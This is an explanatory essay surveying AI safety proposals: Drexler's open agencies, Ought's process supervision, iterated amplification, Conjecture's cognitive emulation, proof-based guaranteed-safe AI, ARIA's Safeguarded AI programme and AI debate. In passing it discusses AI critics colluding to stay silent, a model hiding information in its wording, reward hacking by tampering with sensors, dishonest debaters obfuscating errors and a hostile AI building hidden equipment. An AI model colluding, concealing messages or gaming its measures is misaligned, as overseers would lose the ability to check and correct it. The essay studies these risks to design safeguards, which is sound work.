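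In an open agency, three planning models might each write a protocol for the blood pressure trial. A protocol has to state how many patients will take part, who may join and how someone will analyse the data, because the hospitals could not run the trial otherwise. Suppose one protocol assigns 60 patients to each group and aims to detect a difference of 5 points, when patients' results typically vary with a standard deviation of 12. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

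n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² / 5² ≈ 90.3

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The trial therefore needs 91 patients per group. With 60, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 63 percent. A critic can find this error in moments, and a human statistician can confirm it just as quickly.

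A second critic might compare the exclusion of kidney patients with the results of animal studies. If the drug damaged the kidneys of rats, the exclusion could be a sensible precaution or a way to hide a side effect, and the company can ask for a justification before the trial starts. Once people have chosen a protocol, one agent gets permission to recruit 182 patients at six named hospitals, but not to change the analysis. Another system receives the reports of side effects and alerts a doctor who can stop the trial. A third analyses the data by the method in the protocol, so nobody can pick the most flattering measure after seeing the results.

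Human drug trials already separate many of these jobs. Ethics committees review protocols, and independent boards watch for harm during the trial. Drexler in effect proposes keeping such divisions when AI systems do most of the work.

The arrangement's main strength is that the critics can reject the 60-patient protocol without knowing the planner's motives, because they only have to work out what would happen if someone followed it. It gives less protection against a choice that looks reasonable but serves a hidden purpose, such as a comparison drug at a dose too low to work well. Messages between AI systems could also become hard for people to follow. In a comment collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler agrees that using human language does not ensure that humans can interpret the messages. He thinks other AI systems could probably explain them, but that it would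 be unwise to rely on this.

### Can one part contain the whole problem?

Soares thinks that if developers divide AI into services, either the services will lack whatever makes intelligence powerful and achieve too little to matter, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to raise the entire alignment problem by itself. In his view, the proposal tries to avoid the hard problem and makes no progress on solving it.

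*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* gives a reason to expect a powerful service to be dangerous. Gillen used to believe that people could safely benefit from language models because the models were useful without containing an algorithm that pursues goals. He now thinks this reasoning fails for useful abilities beyond the human level, because a system that can overcome obstacles it has never met must choose its actions based on the outcomes it expects. For example, to rescue the drug trial after an unforeseen shortage of pills, a planner would have to work out which actions lead to a finished trial.

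When davidad, a researcher developing a related proposal, quoted Soares's dilemma in an online discussion, Drexler replied that his argument does not assume any limit on the intelligence of the parts. He argued that harmful cooperation among highly intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that developers can easily create. He therefore accepts that a planner might be as capable as the agent Soares fears. For safety, he relies on preventing the planner from carrying out its own plan and leaving that to agents that do not choose the plans.

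This is a real answer to Soares, but it leaves two other difficulties. The planner's text might still persuade a reader to do something harmful or contain a flaw that no critic can find, so the agency's safety depends on how much easier it is to check a plan than to make one, which Christiano and Wentworth disagree about. The critics also have to report what they find.

Drexler's 2019 report lists conditions that make collusion difficult. Collusion is harder when there are many participants with different histories and conflicting objectives, and when any one of them can expose the others. It is also harder when they decide each case once, with no memory of earlier ones, and know little about one another's circumstances. Suppose five critics examine a harmful protocol and each has a 30 percent chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is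 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percent. If they are five copies of one model reading the same text, they may all make the same decision, and the chance could remain close to 30 percent.

Drexler acknowledges that copies will give identical answers, possibly deceptive ones, to identical inputs. Adam Jermyn, who debated the point with him, thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler replied that developers can use different models for jobs such as proposing and criticising, or restrict what copies can learn and communicate.

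Yudkowsky objected more broadly that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people could stop them, since the systems may find a strategy their designers missed. Drexler answered that he only claims that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, so an opponent would have to show that *every* arrangement fails. He is right about the logic, and his claim is enough to justify research on such arrangements. But a company that wants to rely on one needs evidence that this particular arrangement prevents collusion.

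### Supervising the process

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes two ways to improve an AI system. Under outcome supervision, developers adjust the whole system according to how well its final results score, while under process supervision they judge whether each step is the right one to take. Similarly, engineers could not rehearse the James Webb Space Telescope's mission in space, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding them.

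Ought's main example is a review of the scientific literature. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them could first clarify the question and search for studies. They could then check whether each study was a randomised trial, had participants similar to them and had an acceptable risk of bias, discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. A person can judge whether an AI system did each of these steps well without already knowing whether iron supplements work.

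Ought gives two reasons to prefer process supervision, in which the designers, or people who give feedback on individual steps, inspect how each component does its job. First, the outcomes of some important decisions, such as a policy whose effects take decades to appear, come too late to use for training. Second, a capable system trained on a measure of success may learn to raise the measure by illegitimate means, such as tampering with the sensors that record it. Ought describes process supervision as "safety by construction". If every component does a job that people understand, and none is rewarded for the final score, the system has much less incentive to obtain that score in ways nobody intended.

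Dividing a system into named parts does not guarantee that people can inspect them. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one network that represents the current position, one that predicts how it will change, and one that evaluates positions and suggests moves. The developers trained all three together to win, so the networks only have to work in combination, and the numbers that pass between them need not mean anything to a person. People therefore may not be able to examine the second network separately, even though it looks like a model of the game.

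The same can happen to a system that began with meaningful parts. For example, one model might summarise patients' medical records and another might use the summaries to choose participants for the drug trial. If developers train both on the trial's success, the first may learn to pass information to the second through its choice of words, while its summaries still look normal to a doctor. Ought admits that such joint training can almost always improve results on any single measure. Image recognition and language processing had already moved from structured systems to ones trained end to end, and Ought expected the same pressure on most other software.

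Ought hoped that a process-based system could resist the pressure. One component would examine every proposed change and reject any that improved the overall score by making another component's job unclear. Ought conceded that this would protect only individual systems, and that it assumes a fairly sharp line between components with a clear job and those without one.

One reader of the proposal, in the discussion under the version that Ought posted on the forum LessWrong, thought people might do better to spend their limited time on specifying the desired outcome more precisely. This is plausible when the outcome is quick to measure, such as whether a program runs, but it doesn't help with decisions whose results arrive in 30 years. (Researchers have since trained reward models, which score an AI system's work during training, on individual reasoning steps.)

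### Splitting a question among many people

Ought wrote that its argument contained almost no new ideas, and credited any new ones mainly to Christiano and Jon Uesato. Christiano had described an idealised process called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person has a short time to answer a question and may ask other people smaller questions. Those people may do the same. For example, someone deciding whether the blood pressure trial is safe for diabetics might ask one person whether the drug affects blood sugar and another whether it interacts with insulin. Each of them could ask others narrower questions, such as what a particular study found.

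If each person asks ten questions and the process continues for four levels below the first person, it involves 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people. At 15 minutes each, a single answer takes about 2,800 hours of work.

Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for approximating this process with AI. Developers first train a model, M₀, to answer questions as one person would. A person then answers harder questions with the help of ten copies of M₀, and the developers train a new model, M₁, to give the same answers as the assisted person. Next, the person works with ten copies of M₁ to produce the training data for M₂, and so on. In the ideal case, M₄ answers as the whole tree of 11,111 people would, although nobody had to read more than ten answers to reach a conclusion.

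The person inspects the assistants' answers at every round, and the argument for safety resembles a proof by induction. M₀ is trustworthy if it accurately imitates a trustworthy person. If one model is trustworthy, a person who uses its answers sensibly should also give trustworthy answers, and the next model will be trustworthy too if it imitates them accurately. The argument is weakest at the imitation step, because each new model is an undivided network that may match the assisted person on the training questions but behave differently on others. Later rounds then build on the error. The method also requires that people can divide hard questions into parts that others can answer without seeing the whole.

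Drexler sees this as a way to train a single AI system. It uses many instances of one model and lacks the competing systems and opposed roles that he relies on to prevent collusion. HCH could include someone whose job is to attack the other answers, but its basic design assumes that everyone is trying to help.

### Keeping track of what nobody understands

Conjecture, a London company, announced a stricter proposal called *cognitive emulation* in February 2023. Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most modern machine learning and much human intuition. Developers would use as little Magic as possible and record exactly where they use it. Conjecture compares this with the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers must mark any code that gives up this protection with the word "unsafe",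 so reviewers know where to look.

Conjecture aims to build a system that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It expects a system that reasons as humans do, at about their level, to fail in familiar ways, because people have long experience with human abilities and mistakes. As a test, such systems should be able to replace the people in an organisation without drastically changing how the organisation behaves. A commenter replied that people often fail to build safe institutions even out of humans, and cited companies that race one another to develop AI.

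Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes how this might work in practice. Developers train models for specific, predictable tasks, use language models sparingly, and inspect each part. Users can read and edit the workflow that connects the parts, and a person remains involved throughout. Conjecture says that this will provide guarantees about what the system will do and why.

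This promise is much stronger than Drexler's, and there is little public evidence for it. Conjecture withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful systems, so outsiders could not test the claim. The approach also lacks the safeguards that make Rust's markers useful. In Rust, a compiler checks the code outside the markers, and the marked passages are usually short enough for a person to review. A workflow might have ten readable steps and one step where a language model selects the patients. A reviewer could see from a label on that step where the risk is, but the label would not limit what the model might do.

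The limit on ability may also be easy to remove. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of Conjecture, said in a 2023 interview that he expected it to be straightforward to make such a system superhumanly intelligent by changing some variables, and that the argument for its safety would then fail. The proposal therefore depends on a careful user who follows the rules.

Conjecture also accepts that its path to general AI would be slower, but argues that it would be much safer. In a footnote, it compares its approach with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 after a great deal of specialised human work. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is far stronger and in some ways simpler. Developers who compete on performance would therefore have a reason to choose an opaque system, unless customers or regulators demand something else. The performance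 lost by using an inspectable design varies with the task, and researchers have since measured it for several tasks.

### From separate programs to teams of one model

When Drexler published his report, separate AI systems for separate tasks seemed the natural way to build AI. *Book Review* (2019), an essay about the report on the blog Slate Star Codex, pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were different programs and said there was no reason to write one program that could both translate and play Go. Drexler later noted that OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after his report appeared. Developers have since trained general models that can translate, write software and plan a clinical trial.

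This change weakened one of the controls in the report. Drexler had expected abilities far from a component's task to be "reliably absent"; a vision system, for example, cannot prove theorems. But a general language model that summarises medical records can also write a fraudulent email. Developers can still keep a particular password or patient file from such a model, but they cannot assume that it lacks a skill just because its job does not require that skill. The division into roles remains as a control, and Drexler has since emphasised it more. He argues that language models can readily play the different roles in a larger system, and he was still making the case in January 2025 in "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", an essay listed in *AI Prospects*.

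The other programmes went in different directions. Ought's research assistant, Elicit, which searches and summarises scientific papers, became a separate company in 2023. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on ways to find out what a single trained model knows. Conjecture's two accounts from 2023 describe design rules and goals, but not a finished system that others could examine.

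By late 2026, AI models routinely work as agents, and developers often run them in teams. One instance may write a plan, several others carry out parts of it, and another review the results, all by exchanging written messages that people can save and read. Such a team resembles an open agency, but the instances are often copies of one model, so the reviewer may miss the same errors as the planner. Many agents also act on their plans without separate approval, and some have wide access to files and the internet. Developers train the underlying models heavily on whether they complete tasks, which is the outcome supervision that Ought warned about. A team with these features lacks most of the separations that would make inspecting its messages a strong check.

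davidad, who went on to direct a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wanted a stricter division than Drexler's. In his *open agency architecture*, a highly capable system would search for a plan that meets a formal specification, and people would use the plan only after a mathematical check that it does. He did not mind the charge that this goes around Soares's central problem, if that problem is to build an AI system to which humanity could safely defer forever. He saw the architecture as a compromise for a world in which powerful AI might arrive before anyone knows how to do that.

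## The case for requiring mathematical proof of safety

davidad's architecture rests on the view that inspection by people is too weak a safeguard for powerful AI, since a very capable system might write a plan whose flaws every reader misses. He and others want the system itself to supply a proof of safety, which a simple program checks before the system can act. The idea began as an answer to an older question: how can a computer safely run a program written by a stranger?

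### Proof-carrying code

An operating system's kernel controls the whole machine. Some programs run much faster inside it, but a faulty or malicious one could overwrite anything in memory. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that programmers should have to prove such programs harmless. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy that states exactly what a program may do. The programmer then sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once and can run the program at full speed from then on.

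In one example, the kernel keeps a table whose entries each hold a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may read its own entry but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel works backwards through the program's instructions to derive a logical condition that, if true, guarantees the program never breaks these rules. If the program changes the data without checking the tag, the condition requires the tag to be nonzero in every case, which the program's author cannot prove. If the program checks the tag first and skips the change when it is zero, the condition requires only that the policy allow a change when the tag is not zero, which it does.

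Because the kernel derives the condition itself, the author cannot substitute an easier one. The check also doesn't depend on who the author is. *Proof-Carrying Code* points out that most tampering with the program or the proof will make the check fail, and that an altered program that still passes is still safe.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network messages. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those made by rival methods of protecting the kernel. The kernel's owner has to trust only the policy and the checker. In a later system, described in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, these came to fewer than 2,700 lines of code. Finding proofs was harder than checking them. The filters contained no loops, and a program could prove them safe automatically, but Necula and Lee considered automating proofs one of the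 most serious obstacles to wider use. AI systems that are good at finding proofs could remove that obstacle.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The kernel's policy concerns only what happens inside a computer. An AI system that runs a water supply or designs medicines affects the world outside, so a proof of its safety has to cover those effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple (davidad), Skalse and colleagues including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a framework for such proofs. It argues that tests alone cannot give enough assurance. For example, OpenAI's staff and outside experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

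The framework has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks low. A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one proved consistent with the laws of physics ranks higher still. A model should also represent what its designers don't know. For example, it can list everything a pedestrian might do instead of predicting what the pedestrian will do, and the proof must then hold for each possibility.

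The *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. It can range from a hand-written rule about one narrow property to a complete account of everything people might want in every situation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even "never give harmful advice" is very hard to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may also stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. Every method of this kind faces the problem that a formal statement may not match what its writers meant.

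The *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. It can check the system's whole policy (its rule for choosing actions) once, or check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong guarantees. Level 8 requires tests with a bound on how much they leave uncovered, level 9 a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 a proof short enough for people to read.

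A verifier that checks each output can work even if nobody understands the AI system that produced it. The framework therefore differs from the designs of Ought and Conjecture, in which developers were meant to understand how a system does its work. People must be able to inspect the world model, the specification and the verifier, but the AI system can be a monolithic model.

### A tank that must not overflow

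Suppose an AI controller fills a 1,000-litre water tank. Each minute it sets the inflow for the next minute to 0, 20, 40 or 60 litres. The valve moves slowly, so the inflow can change by at most 20 litres from one minute to the next. Customers take an unpredictable amount of water, and the level sensor may be wrong by up to 5 litres.

The world model is

L(t + 1) = L(t) + u − d, with d ≥ 0

where L(t) is the level at minute t, u the inflow and d the amount that customers take. The specification is that L never exceeds 1,000. With every request, the controller must send a plan for closing the valve afterwards, and a proof that the tank would not overflow under this plan even if customers took nothing.

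Suppose the sensor reads 900, so the true level is at most 905, and the current inflow is 40. If the controller requests 60, closing the valve as fast as possible afterwards gives inflows of 40, 20 and 0. The level could then reach 965, 1,005 and 1,025, so no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the request. If the controller requests 40, followed by 20 and 0, the level can reach at most 945 and then 965. The checker can confirm this with three additions and three comparisons.

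A checker that looked only one minute ahead would have accepted the first request, because 965 is below the limit. Nothing could then have prevented an overflow if customers had taken no water.

If the controller's next request fails the check or never arrives, the valve follows the closing plan from the last request that passed. Every accepted request therefore leaves the tank with a safe way to continue. If the tank starts with such a plan and the world model is correct, the tank never overflows. This holds whether the controller is a neural network trained to save electricity or a malicious program written to flood the building. The guarantee covers only overflow, so a controller that never opens the valve would pass every check and leave the customers without water.

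### Proofs from an untrusted author

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose applying this principle to all powerful AI and to much of the machinery it might use. DNA synthesis machines, drones and the chips that run AI would not operate without a valid proof of safety. AI systems could write both the programs and the proofs, but not the program that checks the proofs.

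This plan works only if proofs are easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one may take a very capable system, but the program that checks it can be very short. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. If checking a proof took as much ability as finding it, people would need a second AI system about as capable as the first, and they would have no better reason to trust it. With a simple checker, even a superintelligent system cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the checker or the machine it runs on has a fault. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people need to understand only the checker, not the proof or the AI system.

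Christiano's side had this situation in mind in the dispute about halting programs. The overseer sets the task, demands a proof and sends back whatever fails. The time needed for checking still depends on how long the proof is. Checking a request for the tank takes three additions, while a proof about a power grid could be enormous, and the checker has to finish before the action is due. The overseer also needs something safe to do when no proof arrives. Closing a valve is easy, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so they would add a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

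Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find that way.

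This is correct for a complete description of a finite machine, because someone could in principle check every state. But the proof might be too long for anyone to find or store, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that the machine has a flaw. An adversary may also be unable to exploit a real flaw. For example, anyone could in theory read an encrypted file by guessing its 128-bit key, but at a billion guesses per second this would take about 5 × 10^21 years on average. The argument gives a good reason to want proofs when facing a capable adversary, but it doesn't show that every system without a proof is unsafe.

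### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system. For example, if rain enters the water tank through an open hatch, the tank may overflow even though the theorem about the model is still true.

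Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail. Their proof did not cover the descent itself or a defective transistor in the computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80 percent.

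Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that could verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this type covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds said such proposals would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

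One commenter thought Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That goal is much easier because a machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that it never produces a listed one requires no model of the human body. But the guarantee would not cover a new virus missing from the list, the kind people fear a capable AI system might design.

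In the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued in reply to Dickson that engineers should design their systems so that their safety can be verified. Another participant agreed that a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a proof that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server would have to describe everything on the internet that the program might damage, and engineers can't redesign all those other programs to be verifiable.

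The participants also disagreed about whether a safety proof can rely on current physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that such a proof might become irrelevant when physics next changes. Omohundro thinks the known laws already cover all ordinary experience. Even if he is right, nobody can calculate from those laws alone whether a drug is poisonous. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn by observation.

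They had anticipated the general objection, and their first answer is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε. A system proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the guaranteed probability of safety over a full year is only 59 percent. With a one-in-a-billion chance, it is 99.95 percent. But the value of ε has to come from experience with real tanks, so the guarantee again rests partly on the kind of evidence that tests provide.

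Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to allow for every kind of harm in the specification. The attacker's knowledge might also exist only inside a network that nobody can interpret.

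Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator who reads the tank's model can ask whether it accounts for rain. Engineers can also check the model against events while the system runs. If the level rises faster than the valve setting allows, a monitor can open a drain before the tank is full. This helps only if the error shows up early enough to correct, which is likely for a tank but much less likely for the release of a virus.

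### A claimed limit from information theory

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims to have found a limit on safety verification that would remain even with a perfect world model and unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

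Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as a single string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that if a formal system T proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs, then for all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

To see why, suppose T could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could search T's proofs until it found one showing that K(x) > n for some x, and then print x. The program consists of fixed instructions plus the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log n, which is less than n when n is large. So a program shorter than n prints x, which contradicts K(x) > n.

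Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. This does not follow, because the contradiction comes entirely from the clause K(x) > n, which a safety check never has to prove. Adding a million random temperature readings to the tank controller's input would make x very complex, but the same three additions would still show that the request is safe. Some policies do have true cases that T cannot certify, such as "this program never halts", but high complexity is not the cause, since even a short program can be such a case.

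Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to each output, as proof-carrying code does. If the claimed limit applied to compliance, this would not help, because a case with no proof in T has no proof to attach. The remedy is still sensible, because an operator doesn't need a verifier that can certify every safe action, as long as the system can find one provably safe action whenever it has to act.

A related paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), shows that strict definitions of safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and as generally intelligent if it *always* matches or exceeds human ability. A system that declines to answer whenever it lacks a proof may fail this definition of general intelligence, but it can still be safe and do a lot of useful work.

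### Proving only the most important parts

If developers can't prove that a whole system is safe, they can still prove properties of selected modules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest secure logins, verified sensors and remote off switches. They would also replace neural networks in key modules with ordinary software, which is easier to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then move on to the chips that run AI.

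The critics mostly support this. Dickson expects verified code to be valuable in power stations and water treatment plants. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but says this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself. One participant in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argued that verification may not be enough, because a hostile AI system could build its own equipment in a hidden place, where verified hardware could not constrain it. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term solution requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, which would take worldwide political agreement as well as mathematics.

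### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas that began in 2024 under davidad. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

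The revised plan of May 2026 no longer aims for that agreement. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who has succeeded davidad as director, sets out the plan and writes that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme and moved the money into general tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that it had hoped high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that events have proved this wrong.

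The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* calls for further projects, in which teams will work in eight-week cycles and a separate group will attack each system they verify. These attacks can expose errors in the assumptions behind a proof, which the proof checker cannot detect.

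ARIA's overview does not report a finished AI system that controls a physical process under a proved guarantee. Its most detailed example from outside cybersecurity is a team working on medicine supply chains, which has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and begun to develop tools with companies. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, as evidence that verified software can resist attack. Its verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter.

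Ammann expects AI to do most of the work of finding proofs, which would leave people to audit the specifications and assumptions. She also lists a problem Dickson had raised: someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system in front of them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

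## Whether a weak checker can judge a long argument piece by piece

A proof assistant can check a very long proof because every step follows fixed rules. Many arguments that matter for safety also contain steps that only a person can judge, such as whether a contract clause is fair or a clinical study has a serious flaw. If an argument has a million such steps, it is impractical for people to judge them all, so researchers have looked for procedures that let a person judge a few steps and still rely on the whole argument. They take most of their ideas from complexity theory, which has studied exchanges between strong provers and weak verifiers since the 1980s.

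### Interactive proofs

The certificates in earlier sections were single messages. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks the prover a series of questions, usually with some randomness, and then decides whether to accept. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he did. He repeats this 20 times. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right all 20 times is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers give him strong evidence that the colours differ.

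Around 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier who questions a single prover can check any claim in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. His method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random numbers. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier picks one of a billion numbers at random, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most one in 100 million, however clever or dishonest the prover is.

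*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes *self-proving models*, which Noga Amit and colleagues introduced in 2024. These AI models learn to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is very likely to reject a false answer on any input, whatever the model has learned. Poor training makes the model less useful but does not weaken this guarantee. The model only has to convince the verifier on most inputs of the kind it will meet. The method works only for tasks that already have an interactive proof, which excludes most tasks that depend on human judgement.

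### Human judgement as an oracle

To include people in the theory, researchers represent human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question in one step. (An oracle can also represent a database or the web.) For example, a procedure for reviewing a contract might ask the oracle whether each clause is fair and approve the contract if every answer is yes. The procedure can be as explicit as a computer program, even though nobody can write a program for the judgements.

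A theorem *relativises* if it remains true no matter which oracle everyone involved can consult. Chen and colleagues report that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers this property essential for any interactive proof meant for AI safety. In that setting, the oracle represents people's answers to questions. Nobody knows exactly what all those answers would be, so a method that worked only for some oracles might fail for this one.

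Shamir's theorem does not relativise. His verifier has to evaluate formulas at numbers such as 17, as well as at 0 and 1. A lawyer can say whether a clause is fair with a certain exception (1) or without it (0), but it is meaningless to ask whether the clause is fair when the exception has the value 17.

### Two provers who disagree

A second prover can solve this problem. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI models to argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can settle, and training rewards the winner.

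*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with software. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model traces what the function does, and the second disputes the step where the function calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can then settle the dispute by checking which version is in use, without understanding the rest of the program.

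In theory, this narrowing can work for enormous computations. A computation with 100 bits of memory can pass through 2^100 states, so it may take about 10^30 steps. Suppose Alice claims that it ends with the answer "yes". She states what the memory contains halfway through, which splits her claim into two parts, that the computation gets from the start to that state and that it gets from that state to "yes". Bob chooses the half he disputes, and Alice states what the memory contains halfway through that half. After about 100 such rounds, only one step is left, and the verifier checks it. If the step requires human judgement, the verifier asks the oracle.

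If Alice's claim is false, at least one of its two halves is false whatever midpoint she names. Bob can choose a false half every time, so the last step is false too. If her claim is true, she can name the real midpoints, and Bob can never reach a false step. The truthful debater therefore wins if both play perfectly.

The same argument works for any polynomial amount of memory, so debate can settle every question in PSPACE. It cannot settle questions outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins a debate by trying the possible moves one at a time and reusing the same memory. Neither argument depends on how the oracle answers, so the result relativises.

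However, perfect play is an unrealistic assumption. Alice may have to carry out 10^30 steps to learn the real midpoint, and Bob may need as many to find out which half is false. Chen and colleagues add that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of which argues for the truth. The original proposal expressed the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but this may be true of only some questions.

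### Errors that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a serious obstacle that arose when human debaters argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Such an *obfuscated argument* can defeat an honest opponent who knows that the conclusion is false.

Prime numbers provide a simple example. Dividing 2^8050 by 8051 leaves a remainder other than 1, which proves that 8051 is not prime without revealing a factor. Suppose Alice claims that 8051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. Bob can refute the second part by pointing out that 83 is a factor. But if the number is a product of two primes too large for either debater to find, Bob can't name a factor. The remainder test is still quick, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong, but Bob has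 to guess which part of the range contains a factor. If he guesses wrong, everything Alice says from then on may be true.

Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, and nobody can tell which. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Checking 100 steps raises the chance to 10 percent, and reaching 95 percent requires 950 checks. Narrowing the debate doesn't help, because Bob can only guess which branch to follow.

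The judge could reject every argument in which Bob says there is an error but can't locate it. But then a dishonest Bob could defeat any long argument, even a true one, by claiming the same thing. Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell an honest report from a dishonest one. In two honest arguments they had partly written out, the debaters' largest disagreement about the probability of any final claim was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. To favour the honest side, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

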